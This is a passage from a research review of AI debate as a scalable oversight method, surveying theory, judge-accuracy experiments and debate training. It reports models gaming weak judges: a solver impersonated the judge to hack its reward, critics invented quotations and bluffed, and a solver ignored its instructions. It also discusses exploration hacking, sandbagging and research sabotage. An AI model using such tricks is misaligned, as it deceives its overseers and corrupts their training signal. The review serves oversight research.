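This is a real advance on the 2018 rules, and rejecting fragile arguments is the right way for a safety method to fail. But the physics debates suggest that this is a serious limitation. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out were mostly fragile, meaning that one mistake among dozens of statements invalidates the argument, so these rules would have rejected them unless someone found a more robust way to make the same case. Mathematical proofs are fragile too, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest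 writing them in Lean and using debate for questions that rest on a lot of imperfect evidence.

The guarantee is also weaker for training than it may seem. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but its construction needs the right answers, so it can't be run in practice. Each extra subclaim in a round multiplies the computing power that the proof allows Bob by about eight, so the number of subclaims has to stay small. The difference in reward between honesty and lying shrinks with every level of the tree. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, detecting it in training would take on the order of 1,000 debates.

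An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who are now co-authors found and corrected the error.

Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails* (2026), ran the first full test of prover-estimator debate with language models. They used reinforcement learning to train the models on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Although they matched the rewards carefully to the theory, they still reported misaligned incentives.

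### Questioning a single model

All these rules assume that one of the two debaters is honest and roughly as capable as its opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask whether a judge could do without the second debater. Complexity theorists have long known how a weak checker can verify a powerful computer's work by questioning it, but their methods need an exact description of the computation. No such description exists for human judgment, which can only be consulted one question at a time.

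No method can work for every computation that relies on human judgments, because some results depend on every judgment being right, and someone would then have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be robust, meaning that its result stays the same if a small share of the judgments change. Suppose the result stays the same when up to 5% of the judgments change. A liar who wants a different result has to falsify more than 5%, and a checker who samples 60 at random will catch at least one false judgment about 95% of the time.

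Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a result that a few mistakes could reverse isn't worth much. They suggest asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless raters, but it doesn't make every task robust. Their example is a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. One bad passage among 1,000 accounts for only 0.1% of the judgments, however many people read each passage. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had also used contracts as an example, noting that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

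Three months later, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of check much more efficient with a method similar to cross-examination. The checker saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first, because it has no memory of the first. This fails if the model can store notes somewhere the checker doesn't reset, as many AI agents can.

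The researchers tested the method on artificial computations that consulted the same kind of image classifier that judged OpenAI's first debate experiment. The largest computation consulted the classifier about 67 million times, but the checker typically needed to consult it only about 76 times to verify a result. Because the researchers built these computations to be robust, the test measures how much work the method saves but not how many real tasks are robust enough for it.

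### When the person checking makes mistakes

In most of these theorems, human judgment is correct by definition. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a person questions a single language model about a claim, accepts the claim after enough checks pass, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The paper proves limits on how often the person will accept a false claim or reject a true one. These limits depend on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly.

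More checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but each one is also another chance to reject a true claim. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts by picking requirements at random. Suppose the schedule has 100 requirements and the organizer handles each check correctly 97% of the time. A schedule with no conflicts then has only about a 54% chance of passing 20 checks. If the schedule has a single conflict, 20 random checks have only about an 18% chance of including it. Smaller checks help if people make far fewer mistakes on them, but Ought's judges often disagreed even about single steps of an argument.

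Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on two sets of very hard exam questions, with a second language model as the checker in place of the person. The answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. When the researchers told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the checker rejected most of its attempts.

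## Whether debate helps a weaker judge find the truth

In theory, a debate narrows the dispute to one small question that the judge can settle. Debates in ordinary language rarely do, so the judge usually has to choose between two opposing accounts. Since 2022, several teams have measured how often judges choose correctly. They didn't train the debaters on the judges' verdicts, so the experiments mainly test the judges, on whom the method depends.

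### Arguments on top of quotations

The first two studies used QuALITY, a set of reading questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three quotes. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with the story to choose between the two answers. Some saw only the story, some also saw both writers' quotes, and some saw the story, the quotes and the arguments. Seeing the quotes made people more accurate, but adding the arguments did not help, and people who saw the quotes without the arguments did best.

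Neither writer had seen the other's argument, so the study may have lacked the part of debate that matters, which is rebuttal. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a round of counterarguments and gave 16 carefully chosen judges up to five minutes per judgment. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with only the story and quotes, 72.8% when they also read the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counterarguments too. The differences were not statistically significant.

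These studies were a hard test of debate because the comparison group already had the evidence that writers on both sides had chosen. They measured only what arguing adds to that evidence when judges can also look things up in the story.

### Hiding the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of question but hid the story from the judge completely. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotes that the software marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

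The researchers compared debate with consultancy, where one person argues unopposed, and assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

The team then looked for the cause of each wrong verdict. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply what the other side leaves out. The most common problem in debates, found in 46% of mistakes, was that the honest debater hadn't used the available evidence well. In a quarter of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

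Judges also stated how likely each answer was to be right, and received a score of

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability they gave the right answer at the end and $t$ is the number of times they extended the session. A judge who says 50% and leaves at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. By this measure, judges would have done better to ignore the consultant altogether, even though they were right three times out of four. Confident mistakes are expensive under this rule: a judge who gives the right answer only a 10% chance loses 3.3 points.

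Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. When GPT-4 consultants argued for the wrong answer, they fooled the judge 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges did worse when GPT-4 argued for the right answer, and were right 74% of the time. Adding an opponent therefore seems to matter more when the consultant is good at deception, although the comparison is imperfect because the team added consultancies and AI debaters months after the debates began.

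In 2024, debates between language models succeeded on the same type of question. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 drafts of each argument and used the one that another model call rated most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, and the judge saw only the quotes and arguments.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Reading the story |
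|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more |

(The last figure is an estimate from earlier work.)

Human judges who never saw the story did nearly as well as people who could read it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for why their result differed from the earlier failures: their judges could prolong the debate, could ask questions, and had no access to the story. The last reason is probably the most important, because Khan's language-model judges gained a great deal from debates with a fixed length and no questions.

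### An easy baseline and two harder ones

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right whether or not it is. Zhang and colleagues point out that a person deciding whether to accept a single chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy. But consultants are told to defend a wrong answer half the time and ordinary chatbots aren't, and this difference largely determines how good debate looks by comparison.

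Suppose a model knows the right answer to 90% of a set of two-choice questions. A judge who gets 70% right alone gets 80% right after a debate. The judge believes whatever a lone consultant argues. With these invented figures, debate could look like a success or a failure:

| What the judge has to go on | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| A consultant assigned an answer at random | 50% |
| Nothing | 70% |
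| A debate | 80% |
| A consultant arguing for the answer it believes | 90% |

Debate would appear to raise accuracy by 30 points if compared only with the first row, but to lower it by 10 points if compared only with the last.

The last row is a fair comparison for someone who just wants an answer, but it is misleading for training. A training signal is useful only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The trusting judge is 90% accurate but accepts every answer, so the model gets the same reward whether it is right or wrong.

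Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind made all of these comparisons in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Gemini 1.5 Pro debated 128 questions from each of nine sets, and the judges were four language models, from a small seven-billion-parameter model to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy with assigned answers on every set. The researchers gave this result little weight, noting that such a consultancy is probably easy to beat.

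Whether judges did better with debate than alone depended on what they could see. In three of the sets, the debaters had an article that the judge did not, and debate helped, though less than letting the judge read the article. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, the judge had the same material as the debaters, and debate gave judges weaker than the debaters little or no advantage over answering alone. Longer debates and worked examples for the judge made little difference.

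The study's best evidence for debate came from letting the model choose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, as a consultant, judges believed it just as often when it was wrong as when it was right, like the trusting judge in the table. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, judges were somewhat less likely to accept a right answer and much more likely to reject a wrong one. Debate could therefore be worth using in training even where it barely raises accuracy.

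Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judges may have had little practice judging debates, since developers train language models mainly to answer questions directly. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

### Is a hidden story like superior reasoning?

Hiding a text from the judge is realistic in one respect, because an AI system may have read millions of documents that its supervisor will never open. A debate would be useful even if it only brought out the few passages that matter.

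In debates about a science fiction story, the judge hasn't read the story but can understand every sentence of it. The software guarantees that quotes from the story are real, and the honest debater can usually find one that helps. Quotes would not have helped the judges in OpenAI's physics debates, who could read the whole puzzle but didn't know the physics.

The results so far also fit the explanation that much of the benefit of debate over a hidden text comes from finding evidence. Parrish's judges benefited from quotes but not from arguments. In Kenton's experiments, judges clearly did better with debate than alone only when they couldn't see the article. If this explanation is right, we can learn little from these experiments about whether debate helps a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

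The judge's ability seems to matter when no information is hidden from the judge. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often. The researchers found this promising because a judge that specialized in oversight might hold up against very persuasive debaters. However, debate is supposed to help when the judge is less capable than the debaters.

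### A critic that knows better than the judge

Two years after Kenton's mixed results, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that distinguishes when debate works from when it doesn't. Their tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and the judge saw everything the debaters saw. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was a proposer arguing for its own solution without a critic, which is a much fairer comparison than a consultancy with assigned answers.

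The researchers measured judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for how well the judge identifies correct solutions and a score for how well it identifies incorrect ones. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%, because it never identifies an incorrect one.

The last column shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of relying on what the debaters said.

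| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from adding a critic | Judge checked: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82% → 31% |
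| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% → 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain was 7.3 points.)

In the first three rows, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when shown only the solution. In the last two rows, the critic was no better, and once it had spoken, the judges did less checking of their own and tended to summarize its opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic contributes something useful and the judge verifies it. They call this a hypothesis because it rests on five pairs of models and both conditions failed in the same two pairs.

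The judge needs help from something that checks solutions better than the judge does. Every debater, including those in the last two rows, was better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that asymmetry doesn't explain the results. Recursive reward modeling relies on the same asymmetry, which wasn't enough here.

In the successful pairs, debate seems to have done more than make judges more skeptical. Judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often but rejected right ones about as often as before, whereas skepticism alone would have led them to reject more right ones too. This matters because macro-F1 penalizes judges who agree too readily, so skepticism alone could have raised their scores.

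A bigger reservation is that the critic had no reason to mislead anyone. It could agree with the proposer, and nobody rewarded it for winning. In the successful pairs, judges who saw the critic's argument scored within three points of the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdict and skipped the judge. But debate is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the critic, and this experiment doesn't test whether a judge could resist a dishonest one.

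Further rounds of argument added little, since judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time with only the opening statements. The gain came from one independent review, which is closer to OpenAI's work with CriticGPT than to the long exchange Irving and colleagues had in mind. Extra computing alone didn't explain the gain, at least on the programming problems, where adding a second proposer to argue for its own solution did not help as much.

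### Letting the debaters concede

In most debates, each side has to keep defending its answer even if the other side makes a good point. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried removing that requirement in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, both models defended their original answers for five turns. In "disagreement resolution", they looked for the specific point they disagreed on, and either could switch to the other's answer. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which could see the full questions.

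| How the judge reached an answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading separate arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| After disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| *For comparison: the stronger model's first answer* | *64.6%* |

Debate more than doubled accuracy compared with a judge working alone. But a judge who knows that two models disagree and that one of them is right can get 50% by guessing. The debates narrowed many options down to two but, on average, did not help judges choose between them. On the hardest set of questions, judges chose correctly after only 33% to 44% of debates, which suggests that the wrong side was often more convincing.

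Disagreement resolution did better largely because it left the judge little to do. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Disagreement resolution had its greatest advantage over debate with the weakest judges. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the experts, these judges were on average 6.3 points more accurate with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger groups did 3.7 and 2.8 points better with debate. Stronger judges can apparently learn from disputes that weak judges can't follow.

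This is a good way to combine two honest models, though adopting the stronger model's first answer would have worked slightly better. It is a poor safeguard against dishonest models, because a judge who accepts nearly every agreement would not catch two models telling the same lie. Irving and colleagues had kept debate competitive to avoid that danger. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and warn that they may still agree on a wrong answer.

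### Judges who begin with a false belief

Judges in Michael's experiment usually started without an opinion because the stories were unfamiliar. In 91% of debates, they initially gave each answer between a 45% and a 55% chance. Supervisors of real AI systems, however, will often have beliefs about the subject, and one of the main worries about human judges in 2018 was that such beliefs would bias them.

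Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested such judges on ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half to begin with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. No text was hidden, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

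People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The increase after debate was statistically significant, making this one of the few results where debate improved on people's own judgment without an information gap.

The improvement is good evidence that debates changed the minds of some people who were wrong, but weak evidence that debates made people reliable judges. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its average to about 50%. The percentages imply that the group had 92 people. If that many people flipped coins, they would get 57.6% or more about one time in eleven.

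Combining verdicts worked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and took each group's majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debates to 62.5% after them. Giving confident people more weight brought the final figure to 65.3%. Having judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. More confident judgments were also right more often. Over a larger sample that included the discussion groups, people were right 61% of the time after a debate, but 75% of the time when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Only 28% of the judgments were that confident, so a developer who kept only those would discard most of the human feedback.

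Language models were less consistent judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% after the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the level of a coin flip.

The researchers also told models to hold either a true or a false belief about each subject. When given a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures probably reflect how models follow instructions more than belief bias, since a model told to believe something false isn't mistaken in the way a person is. The results without such instructions are more worrying for anyone who plans to train on debate, because AI judges would have to give most of the verdicts, and one like Gemma-3-4B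 would reward the liar about as often as the honest debater.

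## Debate as a way of training models

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way of training models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. OpenAI hoped in 2018 that properly trained debaters would behave well "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". The danger was that they would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses instead. Experiments with untrained debaters can't settle which of these would happen, because they only test whether a judge picks out the truth.

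### Debaters with assigned sides

In the first attempts, each debater was assigned one of two answers to a reading question from QuALITY, and the judge couldn't see the story. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) trained debaters based on Claude 2. Each wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's. The judge, also a model, was trained at the same time, using the correct answers. Over 50 training steps, its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. The debaters also became more persuasive, but better debaters didn't clearly make judges more accurate. Most of the gain therefore came from training the judge on correct answers, which nobody has for the questions debate is meant to settle.

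In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed and trained the debaters, which were small Llama 3 models. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but it didn't rise when they trained consultants, who argue unopposed. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story under debate as before. The trained consultants mostly repeated themselves, and what they learned worked less reliably on a different judge.

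Rebuttals made little difference to judges' accuracy in that study. Judges were right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where they instead read speeches by two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments. The opponent seems to have been useful mainly during training, when a debater with evidence could beat one without it.

In both studies, debaters had to defend the wrong answer half of the time, so training rewarded them for lying well. Training can make answers more truthful only if debaters choose their own answers, as in the 2018 proposal.

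### A solver and a critic

Letting both debaters choose their answers freely creates a practical problem. When Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, two copies of a model often gave essentially the same solution, then either agreed or argued about superficial details. Recent studies therefore use a solver, which can give any answer, and a critic, which earns reward by convincing the judge that the answer is wrong. This guarantees a disagreement, but a critic facing a correct solution can win only by misleading the judge, whereas nobody had to lie in the 2018 design.

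Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to play both roles. Each round has four steps:

1. The solver receives a competition mathematics problem, reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
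4. The solver's reward, $r$, is the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's reward is $1 - r$.

If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

The model being trained was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge alone could solve about 67% of the test problems, and the solver started slightly below that but soon overtook it. In the debate training, the researchers used the correct answers only to measure results. For comparison, they also trained one solver without a critic, which is ordinary RLAIF, and another with rewards for correct answers.

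### Impersonating the judge

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write comments in its solutions as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also learned to sound authoritative and to declare some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

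With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely tied to the truth as they were at the start, and the solver's accuracy leveled off near its peak instead of falling.

| What the solver's reward came from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Taking the first row as the baseline and the last as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered is

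$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} = \frac{2.1}{4.7} \approx 45\%$$

That is a gain of only about two points, and the percentage is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single training run. If the ceiling were 75.9%, the bottom of its confidence interval, debate would have recovered nearly two-thirds of the gap.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the lasting accuracy matters more than the peak. They found each peak by checking the correct answers. A developer without those answers wouldn't know when to stop, and could easily train an unopposed solver well past its peak.

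The experiments also suggest why reward hacking spreads so quickly. When models trained on only a fifth of the problems, those rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on practiced ones. For models rewarded by the judge, the gap in reward between new and practiced problems grew only a little. A trick that fools the judge on one problem probably works on most others, whereas mathematical skill transfers less easily. Even a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool could therefore do a lot of damage.

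Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made the decline that followed steeper.

### A weaker judge and bad instructions

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver fooled this judge very quickly when it had no opponent. A critique slowed this down, and letting the solver reply to the critique slowed it further. With both the critique and the reply, the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and a critique alone. The reply made no difference with the normal judge.

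This supports the hope that more debate can make up for a weaker judge, but the debates themselves were disappointing. The critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. The solver replied with accusations of its own, in bold type and capital letters.

In another test, the researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as usual. This happened with or without a critic, so the result mostly shows that rewards can override a prompt. Kenton and colleagues call it a mild test. A model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might be harder to correct.

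### How critics win

Rewards outweighed good instructions too. The standard prompt told the critic to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

When critiques had no length limit, they grew longer, their length swayed the judge, and the critic won almost every debate. The solver's accuracy then collapsed, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The successful runs limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to hack the judge unless something restrains them. But a limit of 150 words can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

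In a further experiment, the critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or its verdicts may have been too hard to change. The 2018 claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie is about what persuades a judge, so showing that a critic can recognize correct solutions isn't enough to support it.

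### Why similar experiments disagree

Wells and colleagues also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics, with a less encouraging result for the judge. The solver's accuracy rose, and with a weak judge it rose more than without a critic. But the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything harshly. In the longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed that a solution was correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

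A solver can keep improving under such a judge because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. It rejects 90% of correct solutions, but they still earn more on average than wrong ones. If the critic wins every time, all attempts earn the same reward and the solver has nothing to learn from. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

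Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*. They had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. They then simulated training by choosing the outputs that did best with the judge. If $J(a, c)$ is the judge's confidence in solution $a$ after reading critique $c$, the ideal choice is

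$$\max_a \min_c J(a, c)$$

which is the solution that holds up best against the critique most damaging to it.

Choosing the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems when there was no critique. Adding an ordinary critique fixed this, but using the most damaging of ten critiques instead barely improved accuracy further. According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over several critiques helped much more than picking the most damaging one.

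More damaging critiques did help on some problems, usually by giving a specific counterexample. One program used a wrong formula for the average length of a random walk. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a weak critique and no chance after the strongest one. The strongest critique tested the formula on a walk that starts at the middle of three points in a row and ends once it has visited both ends. According to the critique, the formula gives 6 and the right answer is 4. The right answer is actually 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other, so the judge reached the correct verdict by relying on a miscalculation.

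| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Hard competition mathematics | Easier competition mathematics | 28 programming, logic and Lean problems |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Source of improvement | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Choosing among finished outputs |
| Limits on the critic | At most 150 words | 768 tokens per turn, but always the last word | One to three paragraphs |
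| Main result | Critic protects the judge | Solver improves while critic exploits the judge | Critic helps, but optimizing it adds little |

The two training studies agree more than their main results suggest, since DeepMind's critic also exploited the judge until the team restricted it. The choice of problems probably explains some of the remaining difference. Kenton and colleagues argue that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems, so the team weakened it artificially by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Wells and colleagues also report results from only one random seed and call them "signs of life".

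The bigger disagreement is over whether the critic needs training. In DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that never changed was no better than no critic, but Gould and colleagues got almost all the benefit from an ordinary critic. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found that an untrained critic can help a judge that is worse at spotting wrong solutions.

The most likely explanation is that choosing among finished outputs puts much less pressure on the critic than reinforcement learning does. Choosing can select only tricks that the solver already uses occasionally. Reinforcement learning can turn a rare trick into a habit that works on every problem, and it gives the solver time to discover what a fixed critic misses. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't study habits that carry over between questions and may have missed small benefits from a better critic.

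### The hopes of 2018 after training

Irving and colleagues had worried that self-play might cycle between honesty and lying. DeepMind checked for this by matching solvers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%, with no clear sign of cycling. To keep training stable, the team limited the length of the critic's output and made the model learn four times more slowly than it did without a critic. The matches paired only versions of the model that were close together in training, so a slow cycle could have gone unnoticed.

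The solver did best by solving problems correctly, even after instructions to get them wrong, but the critic did well by bluffing. Brown-Cohen and Kenton now accept the bluffing and compare the critic to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth is. After training, they keep only the solver's first answer from the debate, so they are willing to let the critic lie if that makes the answer more reliable.

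That is a reasonable way to get better solutions, but it weakens Brown-Cohen and Kenton's main argument for debate. They want accurate rewards because a model that repeatedly gets away with cheating in training may become more likely to cheat elsewhere. In their experiment, the same network plays both roles, so rewarding the critic for inventing quotations also changes the solver. None of the three studies tested whether this makes the model less honest in other situations. Separate networks would avoid the problem but need twice as much memory.

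The third hope was that training for debate wouldn't make models less capable. It made the solver slightly better than training on the judge's verdicts alone did, but the solver still scored 2.6 points lower than one trained on correct answers, for reasons the team doesn't understand. Developers will use correct answers when they have them. Otherwise, debate takes more training steps than training a solver without an opponent, and only half of each training batch improves the solver's answers.

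It is also unclear whether the benefit extends beyond mathematics. The judge in these experiments assessed whether a final answer was correct, and could sometimes work that out for itself because the problems had definite answers. A judge assessing a transit plan could not check a persuasive critic's claims this way.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The agent works in a data center with no outside connection. After perhaps 12 hours, it delivers something like a research paper, and the developer resets the data center.

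The argument makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
- An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers only rarely.
- Its error rate stays low while it is in use.
- Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

The main obstacle to the first claim is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. DeepMind's players stopped improving, but this doesn't show that they had no better strategies. Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking. One of their ideas is to keep training the critic against a fixed solver and see whether the solver's reward drops. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have tried to create debaters that deliberately perform badly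 on certain topics, which would give researchers known cases to study.

The second claim needs debate rules under which obfuscated arguments don't win. The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which Guan and Hou found to produce misaligned incentives in training. The claim also needs judges without systematic errors, such as the bias toward long or emphatic critiques that the critics in 2026 learned to exploit. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. By that definition, DeepMind's debate-trained solver was still dishonest on about a quarter of its problems at its best, though many of those errors were probably due to the difficulty of the problems rather than deception.

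To support the third claim, the developer would hold debates about the agent's answers and actions for as long as it is in use, and keep retraining the agent on the results. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's plan to discard the critic after training would avoid this extra work, but it would also remove this support for the third claim.

The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions it takes to do harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per session and needs ten bad ones to sabotage a paper. An error rate of 0.1% prevents sabotage if the bad actions are spread evenly, since that allows only one per session. But the agent could behave perfectly in 99 sessions and take all ten bad actions in the hundredth, for an error rate of only 0.01%. Because a low average doesn't rule this out, the sketch also requires a paper to pass several debates before anyone uses it.

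Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even with better techniques, it would apply only where no single mistake can do much damage, because retraining can correct an agent only after it has made a mistake.

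## Whether a chain of supervisors stays reliable

The 2018 proposals were meant for supervising systems far more capable than people, and a single round of any of them won't be enough. All three can be repeated, with each trained system helping to supervise a stronger one. Iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling are designed to work this way. Developers could extend debate similarly by having a debate-trained model judge stronger debaters, although the 2026 training experiments kept a weaker judge fixed.

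### The argument by induction

Write $A_0$ for the first system and $A_n$ for the system after $n$ rounds. The case for trusting the whole chain has the form of a proof by induction:

1. $A_0$ is trustworthy.
2. If $A_n$ is trustworthy, so is $A_{n+1}$, which it helped to train.
3. Therefore every system in the chain is trustworthy.

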